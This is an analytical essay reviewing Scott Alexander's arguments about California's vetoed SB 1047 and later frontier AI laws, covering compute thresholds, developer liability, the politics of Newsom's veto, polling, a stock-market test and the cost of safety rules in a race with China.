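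Epoch thought the growing numbers could make 10^26 hard to use as a regulatory threshold "after a few years". It expected the compute in the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in five years. At that pace, a model just over the threshold would soon be far behind the frontier. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs has the same problem sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

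A long list of covered models is mostly an administrative problem, which officials could fix by raising the threshold. A threshold that misses dangerous models is harder to fix, and developers have found several ways to get more ability out of less training compute. Alexander had expected GPT-5 to pass 10^26 FLOPs, but Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned to predict text.

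Developers can save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, this separates a model's capabilities from the size of its own training run. SB 1047 had no rule for distillation. A distilled model isn't a copy of the larger one, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training crossed both thresholds.

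Developers can also spend more compute on inference, which means running the model after training. A model may answer a hard question better if it reasons for longer, or tries many times and picks the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOPs of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, if the model can compensate with more inference. None of the laws the paper compares imposes a duty based on inference compute.

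Counting inference compute as well, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends, would remove much of the simplicity that made compute thresholds attractive. A developer knows how much compute it used for training, but the amount used for inference depends on the users, and the developer can't observe it if the weights are public.

These developments weaken the threshold less if the largest models are the first to acquire a dangerous ability, because their developers would have to test for it and the results would alert everyone else. The ability might spread soon afterwards, though. Epoch AI found that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that the gap between such models and the frontier will shrink further because each increase in scale brings a smaller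 improvement. It concludes that restricting compute may not keep frontier abilities from spreading. On this evidence, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to notice a new danger, though it would do little to contain that danger afterwards.

### California's second attempt and New York's

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state after the veto, acknowledged that all thresholds are imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides companies into two groups. It recommended that lawmakers compromise between what they cared about and what they could measure. Legislators in California and New York kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs but combined it with different tests of size.

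| Law | Compute threshold | Test of money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOPs, adjustable from 2027 | Training compute worth over $100 million |
| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 FLOPs, including later fine-tuning | Heavier duties for companies with revenue over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 FLOPs | Training compute worth over $100 million, or over $5 million for a model distilled from one that large |

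SB 53 uses the size of the company instead of the cost of training the model. This protects startups more directly, and a rich company's model doesn't become exempt just because hardware gets cheaper. But a new company with a very powerful model and little revenue has only the lighter duties. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by moving work from the original training run to post-training.

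The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed covered distillation, which SB 1047 had omitted. The New York version's $5 million limit is low enough to cover a serious commercial effort, but not a developer who distilled a model for less. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

### What the developer would answer for

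The bill's sponsors and critics also fought over the consequences for a company that broke the rules, which changed a good deal between April and August 2024.

| | April | June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fine when nobody is hurt | Yes | Yes, from 2026 | Only for an imminent threat, from 2026 |
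| Court order to stop | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Same | No such limit in the bill |
| False certificate | Perjury | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |

Under the April version, the Attorney General could seek a fine from a company that had failed to write a safety plan, even if its model had never hurt anyone. The maximum was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding salaries, and 30% for a repeat violation. The June version based the percentages on the market price of the training compute instead. A developer whose compute cost $100 million would have risked a fine of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat violation.

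The most important changes came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that critics had feared. He gave the division's three main tasks (updating the threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

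At the same time, Wiener made it slightly easier for the Attorney General to get a court order before any harm occurred. He replaced the bill's own conditions for an order with California's ordinary rules. Under those rules, Calvin explains, judges grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill also no longer named deletion and full shutdown of a model as possible remedies, though a court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate.

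These amendments left a gap in enforcement. A company that ignored the rules but caused no harm would have owed no fine. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to make it comply, but a company has little reason to comply early if the worst it expects is an order to do what the law already required. This was a concession for supporters who feared a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Other changes partly made up for it by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some parts redacted, which would have given outsiders a better chance of noticing a bad plan in time.

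"Reasonable care", the usual standard in American injury cases, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. California developers already owed something close to it. The Senate committee's analysis cites an existing law that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 added a list of factors for judges to consider, including how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models.

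The comparison with other companies would have helped the most careful developers and hurt any that fell behind. But if the whole industry was careless, a careless company could have argued that it was no worse than the rest. The bill guarded against this by making every item on the list "relevant but not conclusive". It also would have voided any contract that tried to pass a developer's liability on to its users.

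### Harm done with an altered model

A developer of open-weight models faced a greater risk of liability for what strangers might do with them. The August amendments limited its responsibility to harm that its model had "caused or materially enabled". In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if a criminal turned its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The bill also excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

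SB 1047 treated anyone who altered a model heavily enough as its developer, with a developer's duties. The threshold was 25% of the original compute in early June, but the final one was 3 × 10^25 FLOPs costing more than $10 million. Mowshowitz therefore wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that anyone spending less than $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning, had little to worry about unless they rented out very large computing clusters.

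The Assembly committee saw a problem with holding the original developer responsible for alterations costing up to $10 million. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour for almost nothing, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across alterations ranging from that to $10 million. Requiring reasonable care was fairer than requiring a guarantee, but it still gave companies a reason not to publish the weights of their most capable models.

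Alexander's May explainer doesn't discuss damages or who should pay them. His unease about the rule on untrained models suggests he wanted developers to know beforehand what the law required, but it doesn't show what he thought about liability.

### Models or uses

Governor Newsom objected to the threshold when he vetoed the bill. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous or more so. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*, Alexander doubted that anyone believed this. He wrote that critics had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small models alone, and that its supporters had gladly given them.

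In April, a coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee in writing that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones, and that the bill failed to deal with "small but malicious models". The coalition was trying to defeat the bill, not extend it, so Alexander was probably right that hardly anyone wanted a stricter law for small models. But the objection has become stronger than he expected, because distillation and longer reasoning have since made small models much more capable, and the $100 million floor would have kept them outside the law. That was a reason to amend the bill rather than leave large models without any state safety rules.

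One of Alexander's sources suggested a more charitable reading of the veto, that it reflected a preference for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. On this view, if OpenAI trains a model and a legal firm adapts it for paralegal work, the legal firm should bear most of the responsibility for safety. Colorado had taken roughly this approach. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained that Colorado's law applied to particular sectors and applications, while SB 1047 covered models based on their complexity.

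For ordinary uses, this makes good sense. A law firm knows its clients and which mistakes matter in its work, while OpenAI can't foresee everything its thousands of customers will do. The firm also has an address, insurance and a licence it could lose.

Alexander replied with a different example. If Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism, he asked, should California regulate al-Qaeda, and would al-Qaeda comply? A rule about how models are used works only if users fear the law. Terrorists already face far worse than a fine, so another rule would hardly change what they do. Meta does obey the law, and its decision whether to publish the weights is the last one a regulator can influence. For the harms SB 1047 addressed, this is a strong argument for putting duties on the developer.

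It works only for models that the law covers, though. Al-Qaeda could choose a small model distilled from a large one, or a model from a developer beyond California's reach. SB 1047 had one provision for small models, which protected employees of covered developers who reported a dangerous model to the Attorney General, even if the model fell below the threshold. The provision did not protect employees of companies that made only small models.

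## The October 2024 account of the veto

In May 2024, Alexander argued about the contents of SB 1047. In October, after Newsom vetoed the bill, he covered the political fight over it in *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*, which, as the title indicates, gives his own side's account. Public records and news reports support most of what his anonymous sources told him about who did what, but his explanations of people's motives are much less certain.

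### The two sides

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety did so through its lobbying arm. The second sponsor, Encode Justice, is a youth movement that teenagers founded to give young people a say about AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive nonprofit from outside the AI safety world. Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford to train models. Alexander wrote that "apparently" somebody had made a deal to put both wish lists into one bill. The bill did include CalCompute, but his account of the deal rests on his sources.

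Alexander described Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as incorruptible. He wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after "trolls" called it a conflict of interest. After readers questioned this, Alexander corrected it in a footnote. Hendrycks had given up his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, but it was worth far less than $20 million. The $20 million was equity Hendrycks said he had turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's company.

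Musk's endorsement excited Alexander most, because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats who disliked progress, and Musk was hard to describe that way. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, also supported the bill. Alexander admitted that its letter read as if the union would support almost anything aimed at AI, but he thought a later open letter showed more interest in catastrophic risks. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

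Alexander counted OpenAI, Meta and Google against the bill and xAI and Anthropic for it. Anthropic was more guarded, writing only that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", in a letter The American Prospect describes as just short of an endorsement. Alexander thought the opposition of three of the biggest companies proved that the bill was not a plot by big companies to shut out small ones. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot, but as one of Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out, a company that isn't afraid of startups may oppose a rule because it costs money, and the rule could still hurt startups more.

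The opponents also included the venture capital firm a16z, trade groups and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, and Pelosi came out against it the next day. The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill.

Alexander's "boring explanation" for Nancy Pelosi's opposition to the bill was that she represents San Francisco and has friends and donors who invest in technology. He also offered two theories that he called conspiratorial: that Wiener might run against her daughter for her seat, and that Pelosi's household owned a lot of AI stocks. The first has some support, since *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that people widely saw her statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener. The second is weaker. Her 2023 disclosure showed between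 $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but her spokesperson told The Guardian that she owned no stocks herself and had no involvement in the trades.

### What Californians thought

Alexander called the average Californian the bill's most important supporter. Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least six times in 2024, and the results depended heavily on how they asked the question.

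| When | Who arranged the poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 62% |

Alexander was right to call the Chamber's poll biased. Its question, which Rosenblatt (2024) printed in full in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, described a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed". According to the question, small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and companies might leave California. It gave no argument in favour of the bill. With this wording, 46% of respondents opposed the bill. The Chamber told The American Prospect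 that it had taken the question from the bill's language. The bill still included a new state office when the poll began, but by then it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford.

The September poll is much better. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) favours regulation, so it wrote the questions with Ball, who had been arguing against the bill since February. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the main question listed the bill's requirements, then the opponents' fear that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power, then the supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% were in favour and 25% against, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Support was 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

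Some of that support was weak. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, including Musk and Pelosi, only 48% sided with the supporters, while 33% sided with the opponents. AIPI also acknowledges that voters care less about AI than about other issues. A governor has more to fear from a few donors and members of Congress who feel strongly about a bill than from people who have just heard of it and mildly favour it.

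### The votes

Alexander's vote totals are slightly wrong in both houses.

| | Alexander | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 28 August | 49–15 | 48–16 |
| Senate, 29 August | 29–9 | 30–9 |

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the 48 and the 16 by name. For the Senate, the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives 30–9, as does *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Alexander's figures match two press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, so he or his sources probably took them from there. It is unclear why the press releases give different figures. The Assembly's journal notes members who changed their votes on other bills that day,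 but none on this one.

These errors don't affect the outcome, but a later claim of Alexander's matters more. He wrote that the bill had the support of about 65% of Californians and "an even higher proportion" of the legislature. That is true of the members who voted, 78 of whom (76%) voted for it. But many didn't vote, and 78 is exactly 65% of the legislature's 120 seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

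### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on the 29th, a day before his deadline. Alexander dismissed the governor's stated reason, that the bill ignored small models. In *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects that the veto message contains more than this. Newsom also complained that the bill did too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Wiener protested that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

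Alexander preferred what he called an ungenerous interpretation, "Gavin Newsom is bad". He joked that when California's legislators pass an idealistic bill, whoever stands to lose hands the governor an envelope of cash. He offered no evidence of a bribe, and his serious explanation was that Newsom owed favours to the investor Ron Conway. In 2021, after Newsom broke his own COVID rules to attend a dinner, his opponents forced a recall election. According to Alexander, Conway organised the tech industry against the recall, gave $200,000 to the campaign against it, and "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047.

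Reporters confirm parts of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) names Conway among more than half a dozen tech executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to fight the recall. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* lists him among the bill's influential opponents. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece as hostile to the veto as Alexander's, says he "reportedly lobbied hard". None of these articles shows that Newsom vetoed the bill because of Conway. Alexander admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill, since many other people had as much invested in AI. Conway had also supported Wiener, so the politicians he backs don't always side with him.

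The case for a different channel of influence is at least as good. The American Prospect reports that a16z hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to press for a veto. Kinney's birthday party was the dinner that got Newsom into trouble in 2021. Alexander mentioned the dinner but not Kinney, and guessed that a16z might not have had the most political clout.

Newsom also had reasons that didn't involve favours. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed to the state budget, which rises and falls with the income taxes of people in tech. Catie Stewart, a former member of Wiener's staff, thought anyone planning to run for president would be afraid of angering so many donors. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, also suspected presidential ambition and didn't believe at all that Newsom found the bill not comprehensive enough. But he allowed that Newsom might have sincerely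 thought the bill would do harm. Alexander never considers this, although it fits Newsom's record. The governor had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, and he told a conference in mid-September that he wanted to maintain California's "dominance" in AI. But that same month, he also signed a bill against addictive social media feeds despite opposition from the industry's trade groups.

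Newsom said SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the decision depends on who made the last phone call. He was probably joking, but the remark suggests that he had no settled view, in which case access to him would have mattered a great deal. Alexander's explanation is plausible as one cause among several, but he presents it as the main one on thin evidence.

He scorned the group of experts Newsom appointed to propose something better, comparing it to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill and had founded an AI startup with money from a16z. Li replied that if a stake in a startup was a conflict of interest, the big companies that already had the most say had one too. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

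### The stock-market test

Opponents had said the bill would devastate the AI industry. Alexander reasoned that if investors believed this, AI shares should have jumped when Newsom vetoed the bill. On the next trading day, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index.

The obvious objection is that investors expected the veto, so prices already reflected it. Alexander replied that prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance the day before. Suppose the bill would destroy a fraction *D* of a company's value if it became law, and investors think the chance of that is *p*. Before the veto, the shares sell for 1 − *pD* of what they would be worth without the bill. The veto removes the threat, so they rise by

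*pD* / (1 − *pD*), or roughly *pD* when the damage is small.

With *p* at one third, the rise should be about a third of the damage, as Alexander said. If the bill would have cut the value of these companies by 30%, the veto should have raised it by about 11%, but there was no rise close to that size.

The test could easily have missed smaller damage, because share prices move every day for other reasons. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the daily gap between the four-share average and the index. On about 95% of days, the gap is less than 2*s*. A rise smaller than that is hard to tell from noise, so the test could miss damage of up to about 2*s* / *p*. Alexander gave no figure for *s*, but it's possible to try several.

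| Ordinary daily movement (*s*) | Damage missed if *p* = 33% | Damage missed if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 2% | 12% | 38% |

Large technology shares often move a percentage point or two against the index on an uneventful day, and averaging four of them cancels out some of this movement, so 1% is a reasonable guess. The test would then miss damage of up to 6%, which is $180 billion for a company worth about $3 trillion, as Nvidia and Microsoft each were at the time. Most people would call a law that cost Microsoft $1 billion every year expensive. Such a law might reduce the company's value by $20 billion, and the veto would have raised its shares by about 0.2%, which is too little to detect.

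The last column allows for the possibility that investors may not have shared the prediction markets' odds. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* calls the veto one of the least surprising things Newsom did that year. Comparing the four companies with the NASDAQ also hides a little of their price movement, since three of them make up a sizeable part of the index.

Alexander's choice of companies is a bigger problem. He left out Meta, which had the most to lose among listed companies because it published the weights of its best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups weren't publicly traded. He argued that harm to startups would show up in Nvidia's share price because startups buy its chips, but large companies such as Microsoft and Meta buy far more of them. If the bill had crippled only startups, Nvidia's share price might hardly have moved.

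He also cited Uber, whose shares he said rose 35% when Californians voted to exempt it from a law on gig workers, which shows that a single state's law can move a share price. If investors had thought the vote could go either way, a 35% rise would mean that they expected defeat to cost Uber about half its value. If SB 1047 had been equally bad for AI companies, their shares would have jumped about 21% after the veto, and the test easily rules that out. But the law on gig workers threatened Uber's whole way of doing business by making its drivers employees, while SB 1047 would have added security, testing and legal costs to businesses that could otherwise carry on. Alexander also doesn't say how many days the 35% covers. The vote was on the day of the 2020 presidential election, so a rise over several days would include reactions to other news.

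The test is therefore good evidence against the most extreme predictions about the bill, but it provides very little evidence about moderate ones. It also undermines Alexander's suspicion that Pelosi had a financial motive for opposing the bill. If the bill made no visible difference to Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, her family had little financial reason to want it to fail, unless she believed the predictions that he was trying to refute.

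### Compromise, or an alliance with the left

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned that they had offered the industry a mild bill written by people who liked technology, and that the next one would come from people who didn't. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, asked whether they should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also covered disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

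In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, Ball wrote that some of SB 1047's supporters didn't believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He hoped the safety movement wouldn't become another left-wing cause, though he conceded that this might work. He considered the movement's members long-term friends of technological progress and wanted to find a consensus with them. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection, and transparency, and trying to agree on one of them.

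Alexander answered that he would once have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted people like him. The socialist press had changed his mind. *Jacobin* had described the fight as "capitalism versus humanity", and Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, wrote that using the new AI tools had persuaded him that they were powerful and dangerous. Alexander thought socialists had sincerely taken people like him for stooges of the tech companies, and that opposing those companies over SB 1047 had ended that suspicion.

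Alexander overestimated the change a little, as he half admitted in a footnote. Garrison Lovely, who wrote both the *Jacobin* article and *The American Prospect*'s report on the Chamber's poll, is an effective altruist himself, so some of the friendly coverage on the left came from one person who already agreed with Alexander. Robinson is better evidence of the change, and so is *Jacobin*'s continued support for the bill in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024).

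Alexander said that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 a great deal, and that the industry had ignored the concessions and lied about the bill's contents. The AI scientist Gary Marcus also thought the bill had been weakened, and told KQED that the final version's value was mainly symbolic. Alexander wanted Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. Until then, he would compare the deals on offer from Ball and the socialists and "take whichever one is better". He wrote that coalition partners didn't have to agree about everything, since the United States had fought the Nazis alongside socialists it found unsavoury and had remained capitalist and democratic.

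That example leaves out the harm the alliance did to Eastern Europe, and Alexander doesn't ask what his own side would have to give up. An omnibus bill would have committed him to rules on disinformation or jobs that he might think harmful, and each addition would have brought new opponents. Ball also worried about how an alliance would change the safety movement, which comparing two deals doesn't address. His suggestion has fared better so far, since SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure, looks more like one of his pieces than like the bill Wiblin had imagined.

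### Objections from readers

Many of Astral Codex Ten's readers disliked the post, including some who usually admired Alexander. One complained that Alexander hadn't mentioned the objections of Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, or Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and thought he would have harshly criticized anyone else who left out such people. In July, Ng had turned up unannounced at an event for startup founders to attack the bill in front of Wiener. Another reader stopped reading and cancelled a subscription because the post seemed to claim that everyone on the other side was evil and venal. A third thought Alexander wrote best about distant politicians, such as Narendra Modi, and less well about subjects close to him, such as AI safety.

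Several people defended Alexander. One had asked around for the best arguments against the bill and found nothing much better than the caricatures. Another thought Mowshowitz had shown that many opponents weren't acting in good faith. A reply apparently written by Alexander granted that there were reasonable opponents, including Ball, but said that any accurate account of the bill's political history had to mention that some people had lied about it. Another defender argued that you needn't be charitable to someone building a bomb on your front lawn. Someone replied that this assumes it's a bomb, and would justify treating a man with a lawnmower the same way.

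The charge of lying is fair against some opponents. Brookings documented several claims that the text of the bill contradicts, and Transformer adds that the startup incubator Y Combinator warned of jail for developers who failed to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". But the post doesn't distinguish these opponents from people like Howard, who had argued openly and in detail that the bill would hurt open-source AI. Alexander could say that he had dealt with the arguments in May and was now writing only about politics, which excuses him for not answering Ng and LeCun but not for leaving them out of a list of who was on which side. The omission is harder to excuse because the only scientist he named among the opponents was Li, whom he mentioned to show a conflict of interest. He also left out Hinton and Bengio, though, the two most eminent scientists who agreed with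 him.

Alexander ended by predicting that "the actual policy victory" would come in 2025, or failing that in 2026 or 2027. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, so his earliest date was right if a law weaker than SB 1047 counts as the victory he meant.

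## The 2025 argument that safety laws would not cost America its lead

Opponents of AI regulation often talked about China in 2025. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", and a tech lobbyist who said that a different law in every state would slow America down. Advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same point.

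Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried on 2 December. In 2023 he had argued on Astral Codex Ten that most technologies aren't races, but this time he accepted the premise of a race for the sake of argument. He claimed the safety laws under discussion would change America's lead so little that nobody could be sure whether they would shrink or extend it.

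### Three sets of rules

Alexander had three texts in mind: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal law that Dean Ball had proposed.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the rules for a model's behaviour | No | No | Yes, for widely used chatbots |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Private draft |

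Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records that Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year earlier. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must have a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a limit on acceptable risk.

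Governor Hochul signed the agreed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay part of the cost of the office that enforces the act. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legislators removed the original bill's requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

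Both laws face federal opposition. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

Ball (2025) wanted to replace state rules with a single federal one. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would require the biggest spenders on AI research to publish a safety framework that included criteria for stopping training or release. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish a model spec, a document describing how they want the model to behave. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for three years in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and disclosure. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball called the publishing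 requirements a modest concession, since most frontier developers already write such documents.

Alexander summarised all three texts in one list, which includes the model spec and whistleblower protection. Neither state law requires a model spec, and only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. His list therefore contains more requirements than any one of the texts, so his cost estimate should, if anything, be too high.

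### From dollars to days

Alexander estimated that METR spends $5 million a year and that Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, spends $15 million. Big companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. Employees of AI labs told him most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He had heard that safety campaigners would next ask for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, and he guessed these might add another 1%.

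If costs rise by 2%, a budget that used to buy ten times China's compute buys 10 / 1.02, or about 9.8 times as much. Alexander stopped there, but he had also written that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years. Suppose that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A rise in costs of a fraction *c* then loses

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*),

where *T* is the time that a tenfold lead is worth.

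| Added cost | Remaining lead in compute | Time lost if *T* is 1 year | Time lost if *T* is 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3.1 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 110 days | 220 days |

Alexander said he might have underestimated the burden by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten burdens of that larger size. Together they would double the cost of training, and he agreed that this could decide a close race.

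His compute figures date from late 2025, but the result hardly depends on them. A 2% rise in costs sets America back three to six days whether it has thirty times China's compute or only twice as much. If it has twice as much, the delay is about 3% of its lead.

The size of the training run matters much more. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to a run costing $25 billion, but 25% to one costing $100 million, which is roughly what it took to reach these laws' compute threshold in 2024. Rules that cost OpenAI almost nothing could therefore be expensive for a newcomer. But a company that small doesn't determine America's lead over China, so Alexander's conclusion still holds, and SB 53 gives companies with little revenue lighter duties.

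His second 1% is little more than a guess, as he half admitted when he wrote that he didn't know the details. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that tracking chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another pointed out that safety campaigners often ask for a cap on training compute, which would hold companies back more as they bought more chips.

Delay is hard to measure in money. The lab employees included it in their 1%, but Alexander doesn't say how many days they assumed, and a company can't always make up lost time by spending more. A rule that held up a leading lab's research for 30 days would shorten its lead by 30 days, as much as a 10% to 21% rise in the cost of training would. A delay before release does less damage, because the company's researchers can use the finished model to build the next one while customers wait. None of the three texts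 makes a company wait for official approval at either stage.

### Where China hopes to win

Alexander divided the race into three layers: compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications in which they or their customers use those models. Clever training methods spread quickly between America and China, so America's large lead in compute also put it ahead in models. China was strongest in applications, since it already led in most advanced manufacturing and its government could override worries about jobs or copyright.

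In his account, China's leaders expected to need ten years to catch up with America in chips. Until then they would accept models one or two years behind America's, smuggle chips and steal American advances to keep the gap from growing, and put their models into robots, drones and factories as fast as they could. America might have GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre while China used GPT-6 to run its factories.

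Safety laws apply almost entirely to the companies that train the models. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to schools, hospitals, employers and anyone else who used AI to make decisions about people. They had to check every year whether their AI discriminated, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. Alexander thought this would do far more harm than SB 53, because small organisations without lawyers might never adopt AI at all, and adoption was where China was competing. He offered no figures and admitted that the harm was hard to measure. Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, with a new compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Two months later, the old rules were still at the centre of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration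 targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

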